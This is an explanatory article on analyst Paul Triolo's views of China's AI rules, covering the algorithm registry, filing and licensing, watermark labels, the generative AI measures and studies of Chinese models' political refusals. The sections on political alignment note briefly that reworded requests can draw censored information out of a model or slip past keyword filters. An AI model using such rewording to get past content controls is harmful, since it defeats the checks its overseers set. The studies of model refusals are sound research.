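# Paul Triolo on China's AI rules, from recommendation algorithms to generative AI

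## Who Paul Triolo is and what the Chinese rules require

Paul Triolo is an American analyst of Chinese technology policy. He worked for the US government for more than 25 years and now advises companies on technology regulation, especially in China. Between August 2021 and August 2023, he commented on China's rules for artificial intelligence (AI) as the country's regulators drafted and issued them. These were among the world's first binding national rules on AI, and they came in three sets. The recommendation rules govern the algorithms that decide what people see online. The deep synthesis rules cover media made or altered with AI. The Interim Measures cover generative AI, which includes chatbots and other systems that produce text, images or other content on request. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, led the work on all three.

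Triolo took a degree in electrical engineering and started out at a semiconductor testing firm in Silicon Valley. In government he analysed China's rise as a technology power and advised senior policymakers, according to DGA Group's *Paul Triolo*, his current firm's biography. He was also the lead drafter of several national estimates on Chinese science and technology, according to SEMI's *Paul Triolo*, a profile from his first job after government. Neither biography names his agency. Kaiser Kuo, host of the China podcast Sinica, introduced him as a veteran of "a certain three-letter agency" in an August 2023 episode, transcribed in The China Project's *The state of China’s generative AI*. After government Triolo founded the geo-technology practice at Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy. He then moved to Albright Stonebridge Group, a Washington advisory firm that now belongs to DGA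 Group, where he is a partner and leads on technology policy. Alongside these jobs he has held think-tank posts at the Paulson Institute, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and, most recently as an honorary senior fellow, the Asia Society Policy Institute's Center for China Analysis.

Triolo's advisory work gives him access that few outside commentators have. He is client lead for several large and medium-sized AI companies, according to ISIG's *Paul Triolo*, and has taken part in unofficial "Track 2" talks with China on chips, export controls, AI and data. On a trip to China in the summer of 2023, which he described to Kuo as "largely client-focused", he asked Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and others about the new generative AI rules.

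It also gives him an interest. According to The Wire China's *Paul Triolo*, his firm works with semiconductor, consumer electronics and social media companies, which have an obvious stake in how strictly China regulates. None of the biographies names a client, so readers cannot check whether he passes on the views of developers who pay his firm. His reports are good evidence of what the companies think of a rule, but weaker evidence of whether it is sound.

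He wrote little about these rules. Most of his articles for The China Project, a news site, concern chips and export controls. He contributed two short notes to DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. One appeared in *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* on 27 August 2021, and the other in the forum *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* on 19 April 2023. His one long article on the subject, *ChatGPT and China*, was published by The China Project that same month, and the Sinica interview followed in August. He returned to AI governance in July 2026, when he spoke to Grace Shao for the newsletter aiproem in *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*. The transcript of that conversation is machine-generated and garbled in places. He hardly discusses the deep synthesis rules in any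 of these texts.

### How the regulator makes a rule

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how the CAC makes a rule. The CAC first brings an issue to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Once the committee approves the issue for regulation, the CAC writes a draft, often with help from scholars at think tanks under other ministries. It then publishes the draft and takes public comments for about a month. Finally, it brings in other ministries to co-sign the final text, which commits them to the rule and strengthens its enforcement.

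The recommendation rules changed between the draft and the final version. The CAC published the draft alone on 27 August 2021, then issued the final version on 31 December with the industry and information technology ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, an English translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), opens with a list of the differences. One new article bars providers from using algorithms to obstruct rivals or act as monopolists, and Webster thinks this probably reflects the market regulator's involvement. Other additions require special care for older users and forbid algorithmically generated fake news. The final version dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". The additions also shifted the numbering, so article numbers in comments from 2021 may not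 match the law in force. The article on price discrimination that Triolo cites as Article 18 is now Article 21.

The CAC and its partners took four months to finalize the draft rules on recommendation algorithms and ten months to finalize those on deep synthesis. They finished the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before the US company OpenAI released ChatGPT. The CAC then judged those rules inadequate for chatbots and published the draft Measures on 11 April 2023. Seven bodies issued the final Interim Measures that July, without several of the draft's most demanding provisions.

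All of these texts rank below a law. In China, the National People's Congress, the legislature, passes laws, and the State Council, the cabinet, issues regulations. Ministries and agencies such as the CAC issue rules, which rank below both. This rank limits the penalties. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University who wrote alongside Triolo in the 2021 DigiChina collection, pointed out that since 1996 ministries had been unable to fine a business more than 30,000 yuan (about $4,600) for breaking a ministry-level rule. He thought this minimal for online giants with billions in turnover, and he expected the amounts to change because China had just revised its law on administrative penalties. The final recommendation rules set higher fines, between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, but the authorities impose them only when a provider refuses to correct a fault or the case is serious. They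 can also suspend a service's updates. If a higher law, such as the criminal law, already covers the offence, that law applies.

### What each set of rules covers

| Rules | In force since | What they cover | Main duties of providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation rules | 1 March 2022 | Algorithms that generate, personalise, rank, filter or dispatch in online services | Promote approved content and stop unlawful content; let users switch recommendation off; avoid unreasonable price differences; protect minors, older users and platform workers |
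| Deep synthesis rules | 10 January 2023 | AI-made or AI-altered text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes online | Label content that could mislead; register users under their real names; prompt users to get consent from people whose personal information they edit; prevent fake news |
| Interim Measures | 15 August 2023 | Generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China | Keep prohibited content out of the output; use lawful training data; protect personal information; label output |

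The recommendation rules cover more than recommendation algorithms. Article 2 includes "dispatching and decision-making" algorithms, so the rules apply to software that assigns orders to delivery riders as well as to video feeds. It also named "generative or synthetic" algorithms eleven months before ChatGPT was released. The rules do not cover government bodies' own use of algorithms, as Creemers noted of the draft.

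Content control comes first in the text. Providers must "uphold mainstream value orientations" and display matching material prominently on front pages, in hot-search lists and in pop-up windows. They must keep a database of features for recognising unlawful or harmful information, and when they find unlawful material they must stop its spread, keep records and report it. They must also label any unlabelled synthetic material they find before it circulates further.

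A separate chapter protects users. Providers must tell people that they use an algorithm and publish its basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. They must let users switch recommendations off, or at least choose an option that ignores personal characteristics, and let them delete the tags the service has attached to them. If an algorithm significantly affects someone's rights and interests, the provider must give that person an explanation. The same chapter covers wages, working time and rest for workers who get their jobs through a platform. Elsewhere, the rules forbid models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

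The deep synthesis rules grew out of official worry about deepfakes, convincing forgeries of a person's face or voice, but they cover any use of deep learning, virtual reality or other synthetic algorithms to generate text, pictures, audio, video or virtual scenes, according to the wording reproduced in Clifford Chance's *China moves to further regulate artificial intelligence* (2023). The rules require a label on content that "might cause confusion or mislead the public". Huang and Curl (2023), in *Decoding China’s Ambitious Generative AI Regulations*, highlight user identity registration and a database of undesirable inputs among the more detailed provisions. The database resembles the one in the recommendation rules but applies to users' inputs as well as the service's outputs.

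The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies or research institutes that build or use a generative model without offering it to the public. As written, they cover nearly the same outputs as the deep synthesis rules; Matt Sheehan, who wrote the Carnegie study, observed in the 2023 DigiChina forum that the draft mainly swapped "virtual scenes" for "code". The provider of a public chatbot may therefore have to comply with all three sets of rules at once. The duties on training data are a bigger change, but understanding them requires some idea of how developers build a generative model.

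A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model, much of it from the open internet, and adjusts the parameters until the model predicts the next word well. After pre-training, the model can continue almost any text, including text that its developer or the government would not want to see.

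Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes after that. People compare or rate the model's answers, and the developer uses their judgements to adjust the parameters again so that the model gives more answers like the ones they preferred. Triolo described RLHF in The China Project as the way to train models to avoid sensitive topics, bias and hateful language. Rules about data therefore affect pre-training, while a developer who has to control the output will rely heavily on RLHF and on filters around the finished model.

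### The algorithm registry and the security assessment

The recommendation rules reserve two of their duties for services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", a phrase the later rules reuse. The recommendation rules do not define it, but it means services that can sway what many people think or bring them together to act. Article 23 requires regulators to sort providers into grades and lists this quality first among the criteria, followed by content type, number of users, importance of the data and degree of interference in users' activities. Creemers took this quality as a measure of possible political consequences. The vagueness favours the regulator, since the provider of a popular news feed or public chatbot would struggle to argue that the phrase does not cover its service.

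Such providers must file with the CAC's online algorithm registry. Within ten working days of starting a service, the provider submits its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information it plans to publish. Sheehan adds that the filing includes the datasets used in training. The authorities then have 30 working days to respond. If the documents are complete, they issue a filing number, which the provider must display on its website or app with a link to the published part of the entry. If something is missing, they refuse and give the reason. The provider must report changes to the filed information within ten working days. A provider that obtains its filing with false material can lose it and be fined. As written, these articles make the registry a disclosure system, and a provider may launch before it files.

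The provider's other duty is to carry out a security assessment under "relevant State regulations", separately from the self-assessment report in its filing. The CAC and the other ministries may also assess an algorithm themselves, propose corrections and set a deadline for them. The provider must keep network records for this purpose and supply technical support and data, and the officials must keep its commercial secrets confidential. The Chinese word translated as "security" in all these terms, *anquan*, can also mean "safety", so the English name leaves unclear which kind of danger an assessor should look for.

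The draft Measures for generative AI moved the assessment earlier. Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan, lawyers at Covington & Burling, explained in the DigiChina forum that a provider would have to apply to the CAC for one before offering its service to the public. The Interim Measures keep both the assessment and the filing for services that meet the public-opinion test.

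## The recommendation and deep synthesis rules, and the algorithm registry

### Triolo's note of August 2021

In his August 2021 note for DigiChina, Triolo treats the draft recommendation rules as part of a wider drive to regulate the digital economy, which he attributes to two causes. The first is the conduct of the large platforms. Since 2016, when officials were deliberating over the Cybersecurity Law, Alibaba, Tencent and others had expanded, largely unregulated, into businesses far from their original ones. Their aggressive competition provoked a regulatory backlash intended partly to protect consumers. The second cause is Xi Jinping, who had begun to signal in speeches that technology companies had to benefit society and not just pursue profit.

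Triolo then cites five articles of the draft. Articles 6 and 11 require the promotion of approved content, and Article 8 bans leading users into addiction or high spending. Article 16 protects minors from material that could encourage internet addiction or unsafe behaviour. He reads these four articles as an effort to stop algorithms from harming people, and compares them with the official worry about video games as "spiritual opium". He gives the most detail on Article 18, which forbids "unreasonable differential treatment" of consumers.

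Article 18 responds to the practice of setting prices by how much each customer will tolerate paying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a travel app offers the same hotel room to two people. One is new to the app and has a cheap phone, and the app's model estimates that she will pay at most 380 yuan. The other books often on an expensive phone, and the model estimates his limit at 520 yuan. If the app has to charge both the same price, it does best at 380 yuan, because both customers book and it takes in 760 yuan. At 520 yuan, only the regular customer books. If the app can charge each a different price, it takes in 900 yuan. The extra 140 yuan comes entirely from the regular customer, who does not know that the new customer paid less.

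Triolo lists the same signals: earlier purchases, a high-end device and a history that suggests a large budget. He objects that companies build such models from personal data without the customer's knowledge or consent. The final version still does not define "unreasonable", so a company could not tell from the wording whether the ban covers discounts for new customers, which also leave regular customers paying more.

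The penalties are also uneven. In the final text translated by Toner and colleagues, the rules set their own fine for violating only one of Triolo's five articles, Article 8 on addiction and overspending. For the other four, regulators must rely on other applicable laws and rules. For pricing, they can use the Personal Information Protection Law, which contains a similar ban, as Creemers pointed out in the DigiChina collection.

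Triolo concluded that Chinese regulators would examine every part of the digital economy and that "regulatory lag will not happen" in data and algorithms. He was right about their pace, but later research explains their motives differently. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows the phrase "algorithmic recommendation" back through state media to a dispute over Toutiao, ByteDance's news app. In December 2016, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief and would not push values on its users. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, rebutted him that month and ran three articles against recommendation algorithms in September 2017. In April 2018, the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

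In Sheehan's account, the party objected above all to losing control over which news people saw. It could hold a person responsible for the choice of news in a newspaper or on a website, but not on Toutiao. Officials took up concerns about consumers and workers later, while preparing the rules. Triolo's two causes therefore explain the articles on addiction, minors and pricing better than Articles 6 and 11, which are about control of the news.

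### What Creemers and Toner saw in the same draft

Creemers came closer to identifying that motive. China already removed content through censorship and supplied it through propaganda. He saw the draft as the CAC's first comprehensive attempt to control how services rank and present everything else. He argued that selection matters more than it used to because there is so much material online.

He also linked the article on dispatching algorithms, which Triolo does not mention, to the plight of food delivery drivers. Sheehan later confirmed the link. Advisers on the draft told him that the article grew out of a September 2020 magazine exposé about drivers running red lights to meet the deadlines that algorithms set.

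Creemers also discussed registration, and compared the grading of algorithms with the system China already used for critical networks. Triolo's note does not cover registration or the low fines that Creemers criticised. The registry drew little comment at the time, but Sheehan now considers it the most consequential part of both the recommendation and the deep synthesis rules.

Helen Toner, then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked whether companies could comply. Her example was Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. The draft gave users the right to see, edit and delete the tags a service attaches to them, but tags are only a small part of how Douyin picks videos. It also uses data on which videos a person has watched, for how long, and which accounts and links they have followed. Toner doubted that Douyin could show users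 all this concisely, even if it wanted to. TikTok already let people download their data, but the download was a spreadsheet with thousands of rows. She expected that users' only practical choice would be to switch off personalisation, and that few would do so.

Companies added the switch to popular apps, including the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the shopping app Taobao, according to CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a translation of a Chinese commentary from 2022. The commentator, an IT professional, needed some time to find the switches even though he was looking for them. He suggested that services should have to ask permission before personalising anything.

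### What companies file

In an April 2023 article for The China Project, Triolo called the registry "clearly a precursor" of the draft Measures for generative AI and thought it would help officials track problematic algorithms. He also wrote that officials' capacity to review the technical details "remains unclear".

The evidence from the registry's early period supports that doubt. The public part of an entry gives only a general, non-technical description. For example, the food delivery company Meituan declared that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. The CAC receives more than it publishes. It collects a list of training datasets, and according to Sheehan, its user manual also includes a question about whether the input contains biometric or identity data. But officials did not necessarily understand what they received. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street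 Journal* report on a meeting where ByteDance's representatives had to explain their algorithms with "a mix of metaphors and simplified language".

The filing documents are mostly declarations. Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a filing guide for local companies, lists a self-assessment report, a text for publication, a letter of commitment and a statement of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security. An official can learn from these what the company believes or wants to say about its algorithm, but checking those claims is harder. The Chinese commentator of 2022 observed that a single unlawful post can expose a failed content check, while the effects of a recommendation algorithm show up only in statistics covering many users over a long period.

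The number of filings has also grown. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, counted 223 algorithms in the registry in January 2023. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* found 3,739 generative entries in April 2025, of which 3,234 came under the deep synthesis rules and 505 were generative AI services. By November 2025 there were more than 6,000, again excluding recommendation algorithms (Qian, *China's AI Landscape*). The CAC has released five more batches of deep synthesis filings since then, the latest on 30 October 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*.

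These totals are a poor measure of how much AI China has or how much the state knows about it. Qian found that dozens of cities pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for each successful filing, which gives companies a reason to file more. But the registry can also undercount models, because it records a model family once and rarely its later versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share a single entry.

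### Registration or licensing

Two scholars disagree about whether China has a registration system, which records what companies offer, or a licensing system, which lets the state decide whether they may offer it. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reports lawyers' observations that many AI firms merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launch. Sheehan holds that regulators made registration closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

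Bit Wise, a pseudonymous author writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2024, compared these two views in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* and asked Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process about them. Bit Wise concluded that two systems run in parallel. The original algorithm filing is fairly easy and largely a formality. Public chatbots and image generators then face a second filing, in which officials test the model itself. Chinese law still does not set out this second procedure in detail, but it has lasted. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe the same "dual filing" requirement in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

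The Guangzhou guide describes how the second filing works. The company gets a form from the provincial CAC, assesses its own model and submits the results with its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also provides test accounts, some with its content filters and some without, so officials can see how the model would answer without them. The provincial office reviews the papers and tests the model. If the model fails, the company adjusts it and tries again. Once it passes, the central CAC does its own review and technical evaluation before the company gets a number. Qian says the whole process usually takes two to five months.

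Sheehan is therefore right about public chatbots. The provider of a recommendation algorithm may launch before filing, but a chatbot's developer has to wait for approval. Zhang's description better fits the ordinary algorithm filing and apps that merely call a model another company has already filed. These apps need only register with a local office, without submitting a security assessment report. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* gives totals of 796 generative AI services with a full filing and 481 apps with the lighter registration as of 28 February 2026.

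Triolo expected this outcome. In an August 2023 interview published by The China Project, he told Kuo that the CAC would "come up with a licensing arrangement" to gain some visibility into the models. The method also avoids much of the problem he had raised in April, because an official can judge a chatbot's answers without understanding its algorithm. Staff time now limits the CAC more than technical understanding does. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering full tests for high-risk models only.

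Companies have good reason to register even where registration is a formality. An unregistered algorithm risks removal from Chinese app stores, according to the South China Morning Post's *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms*. For most companies, removal would hurt far more than the fines Creemers thought too small.

### The deep synthesis rules

Most of the generative entries in the registry exist because of the deep synthesis rules, but Triolo's April 2023 article moves from the registry to the draft Measures without mentioning those rules. His remarks to Kuo on regulation do not mention them either.

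The deep synthesis rules began as a response to face-swapping. In February 2019 an internet user put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from a 1994 television series, and the clip went viral. That August a face-swapping app, Zao, topped the download charts and raised privacy concerns. Officials at first used the word "deepfakes". Tencent, which had commercial plans for AI-made media, argued in a May 2020 report that the word was unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The CAC adopted the new term and its broader meaning, which included generated text. Sheehan thinks Tencent may have helped bring about a milder rule that covered more of its business.

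Providers must check both what users type in and what comes out. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* explains that they must also verify each user's identity before providing the service, using a mobile phone number, identity card number, company registration code or the national online identity service. An anonymous user therefore cannot lawfully make a deepfake on a Chinese service. Companies that supply the technology to other providers must also file with the registry and assess the technology's security, even if they never deal with the public directly.

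On paper, the deep synthesis rules already covered ChatGPT, since they apply to tools for "generating or editing text content". But the officials who drafted them had not foreseen how capable or popular chatbots would become, and the CAC needed new rules within months. Triolo told Kuo that before ChatGPT, regulators had not really "galvanized themselves" to regulate generative AI. That claim is too strong, because they had just finished a rule on it. The episode also complicates his 2021 claim about regulatory lag, because the CAC acted early and the technology still overtook its rules almost at once.

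### Watermarks and labels

The deep synthesis rules require a conspicuous label on content that could mislead the public and a digital mark on all generated or edited content. The rules did not set out the technical details. In August 2023 the standards committee TC260 published a draft that began to specify them.

Triolo discussed the draft with Kuo the day after it appeared and called it "a really thoughtful document". He explained that an explicit watermark is a visible or audible notice that AI made the content, while an implicit one is imperceptible to people, but a computer can extract it and determine the content's origin. He thought China was "arguably well ahead" in attempting such standards and that it might reach agreement on them with the United States and the European Union. He credited the Interim Measures, then about a month old, with prompting the draft, though the deep synthesis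 rules had introduced the duty to use both kinds of label in 2022.

In March 2025 the distinction became part of a binding rule, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If a service lets users download, copy or export generated content, the file must keep its visible label. The provider must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the content. The measures base this duty on Article 16 of the deep synthesis rules. Platforms can read metadata easily, but it is also easy to lose, since a screenshot of a labelled image does not carry it over.

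The CAC has since pursued missing labels of both kinds. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) reports that at the end of 2025 the CAC was targeting services that left them out, along with people who used AI to impersonate public figures in sales broadcasts. The Chinese law firm Merits & Tree reports in its monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026), that regulators moved against false content that carried no AI label in February 2026. It also reports that by July the first phase of a wider campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million items. Those figures cover every kind of misuse, so they indicate how hard the CAC is enforcing its rules in general, but don't measure how much unlabeled AI-made content still circulates in China.

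## The generative AI measures, political alignment and Chinese developers

### Triolo's argument of April 2023

Triolo was in Beijing in 1996, when China began blocking foreign news sites. The censorship system that developed from this relied heavily on lists of forbidden sites and words. In the DigiChina forum of April 2023, he argued that the keyword approach "will not work with generative AI models". A chatbot composes a new answer for each user, so censors have no existing page to block, and the answer can be politically unacceptable without containing any listed word.

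In Triolo's reading, the CAC responded by pushing the work onto developers, and the text of the draft Measures supports this. Under Article 5, as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a provider bears responsibility as the producer of whatever its model generates. Article 7 makes the provider responsible for the training data too. Article 4 requires the output to reflect the "Socialist Core Values" and bans, among other things, subversion of state power and harm to national unity.

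Triolo called the resulting task "political alignment". In AI research, alignment means making a system act on the values and goals its designers intend. Chinese developers also have to keep a model's answers within what the authorities allow, and his April article for The China Project describes two ways to do this. Developers can train the model on censored data, or train it on uncensored data and then use RLHF to steer it away from sensitive subjects. Triolo thought RLHF would probably work better, because users will bring up uncensored material anyway and a model trained without any could react unpredictably.

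Suppose a user asks a chatbot what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989, when the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. If the developer removed every account of the killings from the pre-training data, the model has no information about them but still generates a plausible answer. It might describe a quiet Sunday or invent an event. If the user then pastes in a foreign news report and asks for a summary, the model may well write one, because its training did not mark the subject as forbidden. A keyword filter would catch "Tiananmen" but could miss an indirect phrase such as "the square that spring".

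If the developer used uncensored data, the model was trained on many accounts of the killings. During RLHF, the people rating its answers prefer those that decline or change the subject. The model can then also decline reworded questions about the same event. But the information is still in the model, and a cleverly worded request may draw it out.

Triolo expected effort spent on political alignment to "detract" from work on models that handle images, use software tools or solve problems as agents. He also warned that heavy guardrails could make answers "too predictable and therefore uninteresting". He did not quantify either effect, and he was unsure how strictly the CAC would punish lapses.

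Toner worried more about the data. The draft required providers to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, and she thought Chinese developers would struggle to assemble datasets large enough to keep up with foreign competitors. She acknowledged that the rule might also push them to build better filtering tools. Her objection is relevant to Triolo's preferred method, which depends on starting with a large and varied body of text.

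Creemers predicted that the rules would lead Chinese companies to build more task-specific services. He pointed to Baidu's partnerships with car and household-goods makers for its chatbot Ernie, and noted that people seldom ask their car or toaster for political opinions. In the August 2023 interview for The China Project, Kuo credited this forecast to Triolo, but it does not appear in Triolo's contribution to the forum. By August Triolo was describing the same trend, with examples such as Huawei's models for mining and weather forecasting. He also expected more general models for the public once the regulations were firmer. Both were right for a time, since companies did concentrate on industrial uses in 2023 and general chatbots followed.

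### From the draft to the Interim Measures

The table compares DigiChina's translation of the draft with China Law Translate's translation of the final text, as given in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Small differences in wording may come from the translators.

| Subject | Draft Measures, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
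|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Quality of training data | Providers must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to increase them |
| Prohibited output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months by retraining or similar means | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the fault by measures such as retraining, and report it |
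| Security assessment | All services to the public | Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Services not offered to the public | No explicit exemption | Explicit exemption |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in some cases | No separate fine; warnings, correction orders and suspension |
| Profiling users from what they type | Explicit ban | No explicit ban |

The final version no longer requires providers to guarantee that every answer is true, which no developer could do. Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, had pointed out in the forum that language models learn patterns in text and do not learn to tell true from false. Article 4 still lists fake and harmful information among prohibited content.

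The exemption for services not offered to the public changed little from the draft. *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*, a July 2023 analysis from The China Project, treats the words "to the public" as an addition, but they were already in the draft. Before the final version appeared, Sun and Zeng argued in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that the usual English translation was misleading and that the Chinese draft applied only to those who offered a service to the public. If they are right, the exemption spelled out a limit that the CAC's draft already contained.

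The CAC did not soften the political requirements. Article 4 still requires providers to uphold the Core Socialist Values, and it now also prohibits content that harms the nation's image. The revisions therefore eased Toner's worry about data much more than Triolo's about political alignment. Users also lost the explicit ban on profiling them from their inputs, although the general privacy law still applies.

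### Who found the rules light

Triolo told Kuo that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the main research institutes had all commented on the draft and were now calling the result "something like a light touch regulation". He said the industry had considered the retraining deadline "wildly unreasonable" and was happy that the CAC had listened. He added that companies worried less about the rules than about US export controls on chips.

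The texts fit his account of the lobbying. Sun and Zeng report that industry representatives had questioned whether anyone could guarantee the authenticity of training data, and that seven Chinese scholars had proposed limiting security assessments to services that could sway the public. The CAC changed both provisions. But lobbying may not fully explain the changes. The July analysis in The China Project points out that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and the science ministry joined in issuing the final version, and both have reasons to promote the industry. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, whom Teng quoted in an AFP report that August, thought the changes might show that Beijing believed it was in an AI race.

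Smaller companies had a harder time. *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms*, a late 2023 ChinaTalk article written anonymously under the name L-squared, describes registration as slow and confusing. It cites a news report that the process could take two to three months and that one employee contacted regulators almost three times a week. An employee at a business software company told L-squared that "the public" could include a client's staff. That undercuts Triolo's view that companies serving particular industries had little to fear. Of the 151 deep synthesis algorithms registered in June and August 2023, 50 were for business customers.

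A small company also had fewer ways to comply. It could seldom afford to train a model from scratch, so it had to build on one that the CAC had approved. If it fine-tuned an open-weight model, it had to explain the changes to regulators. It would probably also have to pay a large company such as Baidu or Tencent to screen its content. L-squared found that large companies made up 40% of those on the two registration lists and took this as early evidence that the system favoured them. The figure is weak evidence, because large companies may build more algorithms, and the account of the costs is more persuasive.

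Large companies also faced risks. Shares in iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, fell 10% after its study tablet described Mao Zedong as "narrow-minded" and "intolerant". A start-up might not survive a similar embarrassment, though iFlytek could.

In February 2024, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* also required providers using someone else's foundation model, a large general model that others can adapt, to choose one filed with the authorities. In August 2023, Triolo had wondered whether Chinese cloud companies would need a licence to offer Llama, the open-weight model from the US company Meta. According to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, many Chinese start-ups were using Llama 2, and strict enforcement would hurt them.

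### Keyword lists and refusal tests

The TC260 document was not legally binding, but Geopolitechs explains that it was the only fairly detailed standard for the security assessments, which gave companies good reason to follow it. A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it, so the industry continued to have influence after the lobbying of 2023.

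The 2024 document required a keyword library and recommended at least 10,000 entries and weekly updates. The 2025 standard keeps the figure of 10,000 but moves it to an appendix of reference methods. Its main text still lists keywords among the tools for filtering training data and checking what users type. For models that run on a user's device, it requires technologies such as keyword libraries to review the output.

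Triolo was right that keywords alone would not be enough. Both documents also call for classification models, which sort text into categories and can catch a forbidden subject even when no listed word appears. They call for providers to correct faults through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Both also include a refusal test. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and an assessor draws at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer must include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything about China. This addresses part of Triolo's worry about heavy guardrails, though an approved answer can still be dull.

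For training data, TC260 wanted both of the methods that Triolo had described as alternatives. Providers must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", filter the rest and then train the model to behave safely. In a manual check of 4,000 items, up to 160 (4%) may contain prohibited material. The 2024 document also barred training on information blocked in China. When the ban appeared in an earlier draft, L-squared called it a big impediment because developers often train on Wikipedia. The main text of the 2025 standard omits both this ban and the one on unfiled foundation models, though the Interim Measures still require data and models from lawful sources.

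### How Chinese models handle politics

Chinese models refuse more political questions than Western ones. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time and the Western ones 0% to 3%, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, so Pan and Xu concluded that differences in technology and markets could not fully explain it.

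Not every Chinese model behaves this way. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's R1, also tested QwQ-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, on the same 10,030 prompts. QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13, mostly about Tiananmen. That count excludes slanted or incomplete answers, so it may overstate how open the model was.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate political censorship from general caution. They gave models the same request, changing only whether it was set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China. In another experiment, models refused requests to help people mobilise more often than requests that only expressed opinions, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. This matches the concern with "social mobilization" in the CAC's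 rules. But the researchers caution that they cannot say regulation caused the pattern, because Chinese models also differ in their data and design.

The effect can be large in leading models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a benchmark on information operations, compares how often models comply with requests based on harmless claims and with requests based on claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied 96% of the time for the harmless claims and 18% for the critical ones. The drop was under ten percentage points for ten of the 19 models tested.

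Developers and providers restrict answers at more than one point. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked DeepSeek's R1 to comment on 646 sensitive topics through the company's interface. Some requests produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which suggests a filter outside the model. But Liu and colleagues also found the China gap in open-weight models, which users can run without the developer's filters, so training probably accounts for some of it.

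Even when a model answers a question, its training data may slant the answer. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, reports that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. The study links this to state control of the media, whose articles end up in training data. A developer could therefore train a model on all the Chinese text it can find and still produce one that leans towards the official view.

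Triolo's preference for RLHF over censored data remains untested, because none of these studies compares models that differ only in which of the two methods was used. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to trick, so frequent refusals don't guarantee control.

His fear of dull answers has held up less well, at least judging by refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked responses to prompts about social issues from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese, between the rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 (1.2%) and GPT-4.1 (3.9%). It showed a strong pattern of refusals on sensitive Chinese topics, such as freedom of speech and the persecution of intellectuals, but users who ask about other things will seldom notice.

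### Progress despite the rules

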